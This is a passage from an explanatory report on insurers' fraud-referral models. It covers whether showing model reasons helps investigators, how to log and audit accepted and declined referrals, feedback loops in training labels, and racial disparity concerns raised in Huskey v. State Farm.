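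The 4 stands for the value of the purchase plus the customer's future purchases, which the researchers estimated at three times that value. They assumed that declining an honest purchase carries a 50% chance of losing that sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future purchases, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the purchase's value. After consulting the analysts, they set the cost of approving a fraudulent purchase at three times its value, because fraud brings card-company charges and may attract more fraudsters.

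Suppose an analyst reviews ten purchases of $100 each, nine of them honest. The retailer could earn $400 from each honest purchase, or $3,600 in total. Declining one honest purchase costs $80, a PDR of 2.2%, while approving the fraud costs $300, a PDR of 8.3%. Either mistake alone would leave accuracy at 90%.

The score made the analysts more accurate but didn't significantly reduce the retailer's losses as measured by PDR, because missing fraud costs the retailer more than declining an honest purchase. With the score, the analysts declined 12.0% of honest purchases, down from 18.7%, but caught almost the same share of fraud. An insurer would need different weights, because PDR counts harm to an honest customer only when the retailer loses revenue. A claimant's three-month wait for a repair would count as no loss if she then renewed her policy.

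### Why the experiments disagree

The difference in fraud rates explains only part of the disagreement. Declining honest purchases lowers accuracy more when 85% of purchases are honest than when half are. If the analysts' error rates from 2021 had stayed the same at a 15% fraud rate, their accuracy would have been about 77% with details only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with reasons. Accuracy would have been slightly higher with reasons than with details only, but still lowest with the score alone.

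The fraud rate may also have affected the analysts' decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect fraud to be fairly rare will decide badly when half the cases are fraudulent. The analysts had also worked with scores and reasons in the first experiment, so they may have learned how to use them by the second. With a sample of 200 purchases, much of the apparent drop in accuracy could also be due to chance.

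The option to escalate can't explain why the score helped in 2022. The researchers counted every escalated purchase as a correct decision, and the analysts escalated most often when they saw only the details. That rule favoured the details-only condition, but the analysts were still less accurate in it than with the score.

The two experiments differ mainly in their findings about the score itself. Both found that it saved time. Neither found that adding reasons to the score significantly improved decisions, which is the result that matters for the Dutch dispute.

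Showing reasons may still affect how much fraud analysts catch. In 2022 the analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real reasons. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is large enough that an insurer shouldn't assume reasons are harmless.

The order of the stages makes the results harder to interpret. All three analysts saw the details first, then the score, then the reasons, so the effects of practice and fatigue could be mistaken for effects of the display. In the 2022 experiment, the share of purchases they declined fell from 22.4% to 17.0%, and then to roughly 12–16% once reasons appeared. The green factors may have reassured them, or they may simply have become more lenient. Random and irrelevant reasons came last, when the analysts may already have learned to ignore explanations.

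Three people are also too few to show how much individuals differ. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said the reasons could point to parts of the data worth examining. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, which made the work faster. The third double-checked them. The retailer had no other analysts to recruit. Unlike in their usual work, those who took part received no feedback on their mistakes.

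The biggest limitation of this evidence for insurers is the difference in tasks. A payment analyst decides within about a minute from details on a screen. A handler deciding whether to refer a claim does fairly similar work, but an investigator may spend weeks gathering new evidence. A reason that slows a one-minute decision by ten seconds could still save an investigator two days if it leads her to the right garage.

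### SHAP and students

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people recognise false alarms. Their 159 participants were mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning. The tasks used census data and school results, not fraud data.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged each case once with the model's confidence score and five facts about the person, then again after seeing the SHAP values. Accuracy was 59% before and 61% after. A further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than merely failing to find a difference. Still, participants may have been reluctant to change their first answers.

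In the second experiment, 57 participants saw all the information at once. They judged whether a model had correctly predicted that pupils would pass mathematics, based on 13 facts about each pupil. SHAP explanations made no significant difference to participants' accuracy or reported effort.

The SHAP values did change what participants paid attention to. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants mentioned absences when they had no SHAP values, compared with 11 of 29 when SHAP gave absences a large contribution. Weerts and colleagues found no case where participants stopped considering a fact because SHAP was there, which is modest evidence against the tunnel-vision argument. But participants had only 13 facts, all on one screen, so there was little to overlook, whereas an investigator with limited time has to leave something out.

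Students in the first experiment also said that they took sensible-looking SHAP values as evidence that the model was right. That is risky with fraud referrals, because a false referral can come with the same reasons as a correct one.

### Research since 2024

No published experiment appears to have compared insurance investigators' decisions with and without the reasons for a fraud score. Research on insurance staff has relied on interviews and demonstrations. *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022) draws on interviews with 14 employees of a Swiss insurer, including four case handlers and a case manager whom the researchers also watched using a tool that classifies claims. The tool was not designed to detect fraud, and observing people at work can't show whether explanations improve their decisions.

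The broadest evidence on other tasks also suggests that showing reasons adds little. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better on average than people given no advice, but only slightly better than people given the advice without explanations, a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

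Explanations can help on some cases and hurt on others, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI prediction more when it came with an explanation written by a language model, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming, but it is consistent with explanations causing automation bias. At an insurer, it would mean more investigations of honest claimants whose referrals came with convincing explanations.

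People may also fail to notice when an explanation needs more scrutiny. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decisions, participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with one that combined text and images. They spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones.

People can also give a machine too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants underweighted AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. An investigator might likewise examine a claim less carefully because its score is very high, even if she wouldn't say she trusts the model.

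This is a better argument for hiding the score than for hiding the reasons. In the payment experiments, the score affected speed much more than the reasons did, and the students in the Weerts experiment relied on it more than on SHAP. An insurer that removes the reasons to avoid bias but prints "98% fraud risk" on the file has probably removed the weaker influence, a problem the ethicist's firm avoids by withholding both.

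It is uncertain how far any of this applies to trained investigators. In the Booking.com research agenda *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues doubted that results from untrained online participants carry over to fraud professionals. They listed as open questions whether explanations bias investigators' decisions and whether the most useful type of explanation depends on the investigator's experience.

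An insurer could test whether reasons help investigators by including them with half of its referrals, chosen at random. If investigations took 20 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 15 hours, detecting a saving of two hours would require about 900 referrals in each group (16 × 15² / 2², a common rule of thumb). Most SIUs would need years to collect that many.

An insurer could test for tunnel vision more quickly by using old files with known outcomes. It could choose cases where the decisive evidence, such as a photograph of the wrong car, was unrelated to the model's reasons, and show those reasons to only some of the investigators reviewing each file. If the investigators who saw the reasons missed that evidence more often, the case for a clean file would be much stronger.

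### What form the reasons should take

The fraud experts at Achmea preferred rules to lists of features because they found the rules clear and concise. Tax and colleagues also suggest that rules covering several features may suit fraud better than SHAP, because combinations of features often matter.

Evidence that people decide better with one explanation format than another is thin, and Haag found no significant effect of explanation type on performance. Format does affect how readily people accept the advice. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared feature lists, rules and counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. In the group with low perceived AI accuracy, the agreement score rose from 3.16 to 3.48 after participants saw counterfactuals. Feature lists reduced agreement both in that group and in the group with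 high perceived accuracy. Greater agreement is an improvement only when the AI is right, so an insurer shouldn't choose a format just because it produces the fewest objections.

Simple displays can also leave out how strong a sign is. In the experiment for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), coloured boxes show whether a system has detected features such as urgency in an email. According to the instructions, the same combination of boxes can lead to different verdicts because the verdict also depends on how strongly the system detects each feature. A referral that gives "unusually high repair price" as a reason has the same problem unless the investigator can see the price and what similar repairs cost.

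*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that rankings of features depend on which users are used as the reference group, and recommends recording that group. Similarly, a repair to an electric car may look expensive compared with all motor claims but ordinary compared with other electric car claims. An explanation given to an investigator should therefore name the comparison group, although the paper warns that its recommendations have not been tested to see whether they improve decisions.

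### When to show them

Most of the evidence above concerns reasons shown at the same time as the score. Showing them together suits handlers, who have only a few minutes per claim and may need to tell a customer why they want another document. The payment experiments found no sign that it makes quick decisions more accurate, and in the 2022 experiment it made them slower.

An insurer could instead have the investigator read the file and write down what looks wrong and what she plans to check before she sees the model's reasons. She would keep her independent view and could still add a lead she had missed. The first Weerts experiment used this order and found no meaningful gain, but its participants had five facts to consider and could not look for more.

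Delaying the AI's suggestion doesn't guarantee that people will read the reasons. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, then saw an AI suggestion with an explanation and could choose again. Some spent very little time on one or both decisions and missed an attention check inside the explanation. But the researchers concluded that they had hidden the check too well, and participants who made their first choice in under two seconds were about as accurate as those who took more than 20. Even so, an SIU that adopted this order would need to make sure investigators didn't treat the second decision as a formality.

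Reasons on request are popular with people who already use explanations. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), 24 of 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy wanted some kind of dialogue in which they could ask about a model's output. This doesn't show that asking would improve their decisions, and the payment analysts' confidence is a reason not to assume it would. Investigators may also ask for reasons when a referral puzzles them but skip them when it looks obvious, which is when a mistaken assumption is hardest to notice.

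Links to evidence come closest to what the payment analysts asked for. They wanted reasons they could easily verify against other data, and a line that opens the other claim with the same bank account would meet that request. They also wanted to know how accurate such reasons had been in the past. One suggested putting everything important in a single window to avoid scrolling.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose a similar approach for money-laundering alerts. They are concerned that language models invent facts, make statements without a clear source, or write explanations that don't match the decision. Their system retrieves evidence for the explanation and uses counterfactual checks.

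No experiment has yet shown that links help insurance investigators, but they offer a way to address both sides' concerns in the Dutch dispute. An insurer could immediately show the investigator links to records outside the file, which she is unlikely to find alone, and withhold the score and the remaining reasons until she has written her plan. Some referrals would have no links to show because the score came from an unusual combination of ordinary facts, so the investigator would start those with only the file.

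## Measuring when investigators accept or override a referral

An investigator who opens a referral can accept it and investigate, or decline it and send the claim back for payment. Declining overrides the model. A claim handler also overrides it by referring a claim with a low score. An insurer that records these choices and their results can find out whether its staff improve on the model's ranking. If it records only how each claim ended, it can't tell a referral that an investigator rejected from one that nobody had time to open.

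### Events to record

| Event | What to record | Label for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Referral opened | Date, score, reasons shown, and whether a model or a person prompted it | None yet |
| Accepted | Who accepted it and what they plan to check | None yet |
| Declined | The reason, and whether anyone read the file | Unknown |
| Investigated, fraud proven | The evidence | Fraud |
| Investigated, claim cleared | The evidence that settled the suspicion | Honest |
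| Investigated, unresolved | What evidence was missing | Unknown, or a separate category |
| Low-scoring claim referred by a person | What that person noticed | Depends on the investigation |

The log should keep the score and reasons that the investigator saw, because a retrained model may score the same claim differently.

An insurer could base its list of reasons for declining a referral on the options in the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud's *The Keys to Unlocking SIUs Future Success* (2023), a survey of 93 American insurers carried out with the consultancy PwC. Respondents could say that a referral contained no elements of suspected fraud, was a false positive from analytics, concerned a claim already settled, or belonged with the claim handler or another department. Only the first two concern whether the claim looked fraudulent. The list has no option for a lack of investigators or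 for a claim too small to be worth the cost of investigating. An insurer should add both, or busy staff will probably pick "no suspected fraud" instead.

### Two ways to calculate an acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the share of referrals that the SIU takes on, but sources disagree about which referrals to count. Shift Technology's *Insurance fraud detection metrics*, a guide from a company that sells fraud-detection software, counts only referrals that someone has reviewed. The Coalition's questionnaire counts all of them. (Both describe the division upside down, which would give rates above 100%.)

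If investigators at the invented insurer, which refers 1,500 of its 100,000 claims, accept 1,000 referrals and decline 500, the acceptance rate is 67%. If they closed 250 of the declined referrals without reading them, the rate would be 80% by Shift's method (1,000 of 1,250) and still 67% by the Coalition's (1,000 of 1,500).

Shift also defines an impact rate, the share of investigations that end in a denial, a compromise, a withdrawn claim or a recovery. Honest claimants sometimes withdraw or settle too, so this is not the share that prove fraudulent. Shift multiplies the acceptance rate by the impact rate to get a transformation rate, which it recommends for comparing insurers that investigate widely with those that investigate only a few claims in depth. The comparison is not quite fair, because an insurer that refers claims further down its ranking will usually have a lower rate even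 if the extra referrals pay for themselves.

### The few published rates

Few acceptance rates have been published. The main ones come from the Coalition's survey of 40 insurers, which Sams (2020) reported in the Claims Journal article *Insurers Chasing Fewer Tips From Tech, Hoping for Better Return on Investment*. SIUs accepted 15% of the referrals they received from automated systems in 2019, down from 22% in 2017. These rates don't show how many of the accepted referrals proved fraudulent, or how many of the others would have if investigated.

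The fall surprised Dennis Jay, who wrote the Coalition's report and had expected the rate to keep rising, as it had between 2015 and 2017. He suggested that insurers new to automated systems get fewer usable referrals from them, which would lower the average as more insurers adopted the technology. A vice president at the software firm Friss thought that investigators had become better at recognising which referrals were worth pursuing. He and a consultant at SAS also pointed to units that specialise in major cases. These units sift through many referrals but open few investigations, each of which may involve hundreds of linked claims.

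The number of cases per investigator fell over the same two years, from 12 to 10.7 a month for field investigators and from 24 to 17 for desk investigators. That seems to count against the idea that SIUs were overwhelmed, unless each case had become much larger. Data on outcomes would help to separate these explanations, because if investigators had become more selective, a larger share of the accepted referrals should have proved fraudulent. With only 40 insurers, a change in which companies answered could also have moved the average.

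The 2023 survey collected insurers' acceptance rates, but the public summary omits them, and the Coalition sends the full report mainly to the insurers that took part. Ward Benchmarking (2020) offered another survey of SIU operations, commissioned by the Coalition, for $3,000. The 2023 summary reports that 70% of insurers use the number of accepted referrals to assess their SIU, which means many managers have figures that outsiders don't. It also reports that 83% of insurers get more than half of their referrals from people, so automated referrals are still a minority at most insurers.

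Vendors publish higher figures. Accenture's *AI-Native Fraud Detection*, which promotes Shift's software, gives a "hit rate" of 75% against an industry average of 35%. A hit is an alert that the fraud handler declared suspicious, so the rate measures how often handlers agree with the software, not how often fraud is proven. Shift Technology's *Agentic AI to fight fraud efficiently* advertises an acceptance rate four times higher and an impact rate of "up to 61%". Four times higher could mean 60% or 20%, depending on whether the baseline was 15% or 5%, and "up to" describes the best result, not a typical one.

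### What a high acceptance rate can mean

A high acceptance rate, like the 98% in the earlier example, can come from good referrals, from investigators who defer to the score, or from investigators who are too busy to question it.

A heavy workload pushes investigators toward whichever choice takes less effort. If an investigator can accept a referral with one click but has to write a paragraph to decline it, a busy week raises the acceptance rate. A busy week lowers the rate if accepting commits her to weeks of work and her manager counts closed files. A low acceptance rate is therefore as ambiguous as a high one, since it may reflect weak referrals, distrust of the model or a shortage of staff.

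An insurer can check whether workload affects acceptance by comparing acceptance rates in busy and quiet weeks for referrals with similar scores. To test whether investigators defer to the score, it could hide the score on a random share of referrals. If acceptance dropped sharply for those referrals, investigators had probably been relying on it. The insurer could also slip in a few old referrals that an earlier investigator had cleared using evidence already in the file. Careful investigators should decline most of them.

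A record of staff decisions from before the tool was introduced would also help. The chief analytics officer interviewed by van den Berg and colleagues said that the firm had run its model alongside normal work for quite some time before using it. The firm wanted to see how the model performed, but such a trial also shows which claims staff pick out when no score can influence them.

None of these checks works if software accepts the referrals. Shift Technology advertises explanations that help to "validate and automate acceptance for investigation". If an insurer automated this step, the acceptance rate would no longer measure anyone's judgement. The log should therefore record whether a person or a program accepted each referral.

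### What researchers saw at two British insurers

*How the detection of insurance fraud succeeds and fails* (Morley, Ball and Ormerod, 2006) gives the closest published view of how insurance staff treat warnings of fraud. An ethnographer spent two months in the motor claims departments of one large insurer and a week at another, sitting with staff, recording conversations and asking people to think aloud as they worked. Most of the people she observed were claim handlers. The software they used is long outdated, but the pressures on them are still familiar.

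The first insurer had handlers fill in a sheet of fraud indicators for every new claim. If a claim showed enough indicators, a designated colleague was supposed to refer it to a loss adjuster, usually at an outside firm, for further checks. The insurer reported saving about five times what the scheme cost. Yet handlers referred few suspicious claims, because managers judged them on speed and the number of claims they processed. Handlers dismissed the indicators by pointing out that the car was cheap, the claim was small or the customer had been with the company for a while. The designated colleagues complained that referrals made them miss their own targets.

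Handlers overrode the warnings before any referral reached an investigator, so the investigators' acceptance rate would not have shown this. An insurer has to log the warnings that handlers dismiss as well as the referrals that investigators decline.

The checklist also discouraged handlers from acting on suspicions it didn't cover. One handler suspected that a customer had hidden a driving conviction, but didn't refer the claim because it showed only one indicator. While the ethnographer observed the team that took first reports of claims, the checklist alone identified no suspicious claims. Experienced staff were good at noticing things that didn't fit. One questioned how a thief could have taken a camera from a car boot without damaging the car. Another recognised her own street in a photograph offered as proof that a claimant owned a car reported stolen. The car stood outside a house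 known for criminals.

Staff often did nothing with these observations. One handler thought it odd that a claimant had sent in many documents before anyone asked for them, and a database showed that the car had already been written off once, but the handler recorded neither fact. Staff also said they never came across fraud, even as they described suspicious cases, because they used the word only for large cases that had probably gone to court. They would probably report more on a form with the question "What doesn't fit?" than on one with the question "Is this fraud?"

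The design of the claims software also seemed to matter. The ethnographer saw several handlers record anomalies in the system that showed all earlier notes together, but saw nobody do so in the other system, which showed only the first line of each earlier note.

One of the insurers gave its investigators a data-mining tool that matched claims against other records. Over several days they reviewed thousands of matches, found 25 that looked suspect and considered one worth investigating further. A few days with one tool are not enough to tell whether this very low acceptance rate was due to poor matches or to investigators missing something. Morley and colleagues concluded that many of the matches were redundant and that interpreting them took considerable knowledge of fraud.

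Less experienced staff could make the opposite mistake. When the first insurer gave some handlers access to shared claims databases, the handlers often took a match to mean they had found a fraudster, although it showed only that the person had claimed before. Data-entry errors also produced many false matches.

### A tool built from the fieldwork

The same research project used these observations to design software. *Using Ethnography To Design a Mass Detection Tool(MDT) For The Early Discovery* (Ormerod, Morley and colleagues, 2003) describes a system for handlers that combines fraud indicators in a Bayesian belief network, a model that updates the probability of fraud as evidence comes in. Each indicator is weighted by how well it predicts a particular type of fraud, so a nervous caller and a forged invoice need not count equally, as they would in a checklist that only counts indicators.

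The handlers can also record anomalies that match no indicator, so they could enter the camera taken from an undamaged car. Ormerod, Ball and Morley studied how expert fraud investigators reason, then extended the work to the investigation stage in *Informing the development of a fraud prevention toolset through a situated analysis* (2012). They aimed to give inexperienced handlers some of the experts' methods. Basing a tool on how people work should make them more willing to use it, but we can't tell from fieldwork whether it catches more fraud.

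### Veterans' distrust and over-reliance

At one Dutch insurer, managers worried about staff ignoring the model or trusting it too much. The chief analytics officer imagined a good fraud handler asking, "why should I trust your model? I have 20 plus years of experience". The head of anti-fraud said some investigators had done the work for 30 years, and that changing how they looked at claims was harder than building the model.

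The firm responded by involving staff early, because people who had no part in developing a model tend not to trust it. The chief analytics officer also found sceptics useful. When someone objects to part of the model, the firm checks the objection and either fixes the fault or shows the sceptic why that part can be trusted. The head of anti-fraud said handlers are trained to keep looking for new schemes themselves.

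Verisk's *The critical role fraud scenarios play in advanced analytics*, a 2020 vendor paper, also reports that SIUs lose confidence in a model when the reasons for its scores are vague or unintuitive. Verisk recommends building the reasons from combinations of familiar business rules and letting SIUs test new combinations themselves. One combination might be an injury claim involving people linked to a fraud-ring investigation, an earlier injury and at least four other claims.

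These are the views of managers and a vendor, and neither source measured whether involving staff changed their decisions. To tell whether the veterans were right to decline referrals, an insurer has to find out whether those claims were fraudulent. Even then, it will rarely have enough cases to judge one person. If a veteran declines 60 referrals a year and the insurer investigates a fifth of them anyway, it has only 12 cases.

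### Auditing declined referrals

The invented insurer spends $800 on each investigation and saves $6,000 on each fraud it proves. Its investigators accept 1,000 referrals, find 390 frauds among them, and decline another 500 referrals. To estimate how many of the declined referrals are fraudulent, the insurer investigates 100 of them chosen at random. It finds 12 frauds, which implies about 60 among all 500.

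| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,000 | 500 |
| Frauds | 390 | About 60 |
| Share fraudulent | 39% | About 12% |
| Cost of investigating them all | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Savings from proving the frauds | $2,340,000 | About $360,000 |

Without the audit, declining the 500 referrals would have saved $400,000 in investigations and lost about $360,000 to undetected fraud, a net gain of $40,000. But this estimate depends on just 12 frauds, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of declined referrals that are fraudulent runs from roughly 7% to 20%. At 7%, the insurer would miss 35 frauds and still gain a net $190,000, while at 20% it would miss 100 and lose a net $200,000. The interval includes the break-even precision of 13.3%, so this sample can't show whether the overrides save money.

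A larger audit would not help much. To distinguish 12% from 13.3% with reasonable confidence, the insurer would need to investigate about 2,300 declined referrals, more than four times as many as it has. Little money depends on the answer anyway when the true figure is that close to break-even. The audit is more useful for catching large mistakes. If 30 of the 100 audited referrals had been fraudulent, the interval would be about 22% to 40%, and the insurer would know that its investigators were declining too many.

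The sample shows that the investigators aren't declining referrals at random, because the accepted and declined groups have different shares of fraud. But the investigators may still add little to the model's ranking. If the 500 referrals with the lowest scores also contained about 60 frauds, the insurer could have done equally well by raising its threshold. It can estimate how many frauds those 500 contained from the accepted and audited claims among them.

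The audit costs $80,000 and recovers $72,000, so it is far cheaper than investigating a random sample of claims the model never flagged. It also subjects 88 honest claimants to an investigation only to check the insurer's own staff. The insurer could pay all 100 claimants on time and investigate afterwards, but it would then have to recover the money from the 12 who committed fraud.

The insurer should draw the audit sample at random, because a manager who picks the files that look interesting will overestimate how much fraud was missed. The audited claims should go to investigators who didn't originally decline them and who preferably don't know which files belong to the audit. These investigators will still miss some fraud, so the true number of missed frauds is probably somewhat higher than the estimate.

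It would also be useful to know which reasons for declining are least reliable, but 100 files are too few to show this. If they were split evenly among five reasons, each reason would have 20 files, and finding 2 frauds in 20 is compatible with a true fraud rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. An insurer would have to combine several years of audits to compare the reasons.

### How decisions return to the model as labels

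Investigators' decisions also shape the next model. Verisk recommends using investigative actions as training targets, including whether the SIU reviewed a claim, whether it accepted the claim and how the case ended. The outcome of the case is the best of these targets. At the invented insurer, 610 of the 1,000 referrals that investigators accepted did not end in proven fraud. A model trained to predict acceptance would therefore learn what investigators find worth pursuing, and could achieve a high acceptance rate without finding any more fraud.

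If the insurer recorded declined referrals as honest claims, it would mislabel about 60 fraudulent claims, or 13% of all the fraud among its referrals. These errors would be concentrated in the kinds of claim investigators prefer to avoid.

Suppose investigators decline nearly every referral below $1,000 because it isn't worth their time. If the insurer records those claims as honest, the next model trained on its records will score small claims as low risk and stop flagging them. The acceptance rate then rises because investigators no longer receive the referrals they used to decline. Managers see an improvement, but the insurer is paying false claims under $1,000. This is a form of selection bias created by the insurer's own records.

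A declined referral should therefore be labeled "unknown" unless an audit settles it. The insurer can leave unaudited referrals out of the training data and count each audited one five times, since the 100 audited claims represent 500. The 12 frauds then count as 60 and the 88 honest claims as 440. A single unusual claim in the audit also counts five times, which is another reason to combine several years.

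Claims that handlers refer despite a low score are especially valuable because they can reveal fraud that the model missed. The Dutch head of anti-fraud wanted to hear about every such case, to find out whether the score should have been higher or the fraudsters were using a new scheme. These referrals can also pay for themselves. If the invented insurer's handlers referred another 200 low-scoring claims and 40 proved fraudulent, the investigations would cost $160,000 and save $240,000. The insurer should also log the referrals that uncover no fraud, or it will remember only the handlers' successes.

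It is as important to give investigation results to staff as to feed them into the model. At the first British insurer, handlers rarely learned what had happened to a claim they had referred, and they seemed resigned to nothing coming of their suspicions. At the second, a handler spotted a forged certificate from a car's annual roadworthiness test, and an investigator phoned back to confirm the forgery. Morley and colleagues recommend giving such feedback to everyone who handled a fraudulent case and using the results to revise the fraud indicators. Handlers should also hear about the claims that investigators cleared, because otherwise they can't tell which of their suspicions are usually wrong.

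## Checking whether referrals burden some groups more

The invented insurer refers 1,500 claims a year, and 1,050 of those claimants are honest. If the same groups are repeatedly overrepresented among the 1,050, the insurer is treating those groups worse than its other customers, even if nobody intended it.

### What a false referral costs an honest claimant

An investigation usually delays a claim, and some losses grow during the delay. Huskey and Wynn (2023) describe this in *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, from a lawsuit against State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States. No court has tested their accounts, and it is not known whether a fraud score affected either claim.

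Jacqueline Huskey says that hail damaged her roof in June 2021 and that she heard nothing from State Farm for more than a month. Nearly four months after she filed her claim, the insurer agreed to pay for interior repairs only. By then the roof had leaked into her kitchen and two bathrooms. Riian Wynn says her storm claim took over eight months and at least 50 interactions with staff. She had to supply documents and estimates that State Farm didn't require from her neighbour, who had similar damage.

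A business owner can lose more when an insurer suspects fraud. The Star Tribune describes the case of Darryl Williams, whose six-apartment building in Chicago had a burst pipe in 2017. He said an adjuster didn't believe him and told him there was a lot of fraud in his area. State Farm eventually paid a small fraction of his claim, and he sold his buildings to pay his bills.

Some honest claimants may give up their claims, and an insurer's impact rate would include those withdrawals as successes. The head of anti-fraud whom van den Berg and colleagues interviewed preferred missing some fraud to catching more with less ethical methods.

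### The allegations in Huskey v. State Farm

Huskey sued State Farm in a federal court in Illinois in December 2022, and Wynn joined the case in March 2023. They want to represent Black homeowners in six Midwestern states. They allege that State Farm has used software since at least 2018 to predict fraud and to separate claims it can pay quickly from claims that need scrutiny. They also allege that the software sends Black homeowners' claims for scrutiny more often.

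The suit relies on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. It doesn't claim that State Farm intended those effects. Besides damages, the plaintiffs want the court to make State Farm monitor or audit its tools, according to *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a page by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, one of the law firms representing them.

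Their main statistical evidence is a 2021 survey of State Farm customers by the polling company YouGov.

| Customers' experience | White (648 people) | Black (151 people) | Probability of such a gap by chance, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| State Farm asked for extra documents | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| The claim took three or more interactions | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

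The gap in paperwork is the most convincing. If the respondents were a simple random sample, its 95% confidence interval would be about 9 to 27 percentage points, compared with about 1 to 17 for the gap in payment within a month.

However, these questions measure burdens, not fraud referrals. An insurer might also ask for more documents because the damage is complicated. And even if race explains the gaps, claim handlers could have caused them without software.

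State Farm (2023) raised similar objections when it asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the survey's dividing lines "patently arbitrary" and said there was no sign that the survey had controlled for anything except race. It also argued that the plaintiffs hadn't identified any algorithm, explained how it was biased or shown that it affected their claims. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025) reports that a company spokesman later denied the allegations.

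### What the court has decided

In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage a judge must assume that the alleged facts are true and ask only whether they make a plausible case. Kendall found that the complaint plausibly alleged a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them. She left the dispute over the survey's methods for later.

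The surviving claim rests on a section of the Fair Housing Act that bars discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. Kendall reasoned that home insurance is such a service because lenders require it. She dismissed the claims under two other parts of the Act. She also dismissed Huskey's request for an order changing State Farm's practices, because Huskey was no longer a customer.

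The parties then argued over what evidence State Farm had to hand over. In a February 2024 order, which appears in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any of the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The judge told the parties to identify the tools first and left class-wide claims data for a second phase. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025), another judge granted State Farm a protective order and largely denied the plaintiffs' motion to force it to disclose more.

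The Clearinghouse reported that, as of 19 February 2026, the parties were still gathering evidence and the court had not decided whether to certify the class. Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, published later that year, also describes the case as at this stage. Neither source reports a finding on whether State Farm's tools discriminate.

Legal Reader's *State Farm Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination* (2025) describes a related allegation from an Alabama couple, who say State Farm examined their claims more closely because of their race and disability.

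### How a proxy gets into a model

An insurer can remove race or country of origin from its data and still have a model that responds to it, because other information can act as a proxy. One Dutch insurer in the study by van den Berg and colleagues had excluded country of origin from its fraud model, but its "marital status" field could contain "married outside of the Netherlands" as well as yes or no. A model could use that value as a sign that a customer came from abroad.

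The chief analytics officer said the firm had not used the category deliberately. The firm discovered the proxy with a bias-detection tool it had built, and recoded the field to yes or no. The study doesn't report whether the change reduced false referrals of customers born abroad. The model might still have picked up the same information from other data. A computer scientist told Bloomberg Law that people's names, jobs, purchases and addresses all correlate with race.

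Another Dutch interviewee, the manager of a centre against financial crime, called area codes "a no go" for fraud detection. The manager thought an insurer can't take a claim out of automatic payment just because of where the claimant lives. But the manager accepted area codes for pricing, and mentioned paying a little less for car insurance than people two postcodes away.

It is reasonable to treat area differently in pricing and in fraud referrals. Pricing by area spreads the expected cost of accidents among the people who live there, whereas a fraud referral based on area treats one person as possibly dishonest because of what the neighbours did. An insurer could object that it will miss some fraud if it ignores real differences between areas, but the differences in its records may come from selection bias. Dropping the area code doesn't help much if the model can infer the area from the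 claimant's garage.

The outcome a model predicts can also be a proxy. Huskey and Wynn cite a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm had learned from past health care spending, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Fraud labels can be a similarly poor proxy for actual fraud.

### Two groups with the same fraud rate

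Suppose the invented insurer's 100,000 claims come equally from two groups of customers, A and B, and 2% of the claims in each group are fraudulent. The insurer investigates every referral.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Referrals | 500 | 1,000 |
| Proven frauds | 150 | 300 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Recall | 15% | 30% |
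| Honest claimants investigated | 350 of 49,000 (0.71%) | 700 of 49,000 (1.43%) |

The insurer investigates honest members of group B twice as often as honest members of group A, but it would miss this difference if it compared only precision, which is the same for both groups. At the earlier figure of $150 per delayed claimant, the delays cost honest members of group B $105,000 and honest members of group A $52,500.

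The insurer's records then show twice as much fraud in group B, so the next model trained on them will predict twice as much fraud in that group. Huskey and Wynn, citing the Center for Economic Justice, an American consumer group, argue that such a cycle will keep increasing the scrutiny of Black claimants.

Whether the gap widens depends on how the insurer uses its records. If the insurer divided the next 1,500 referrals in proportion to recorded fraud, group B would get 1,000 again and the gap would stay the same. If the new model instead raised the score of every claim in group B, more of those claims would pass the threshold and the gap would widen.

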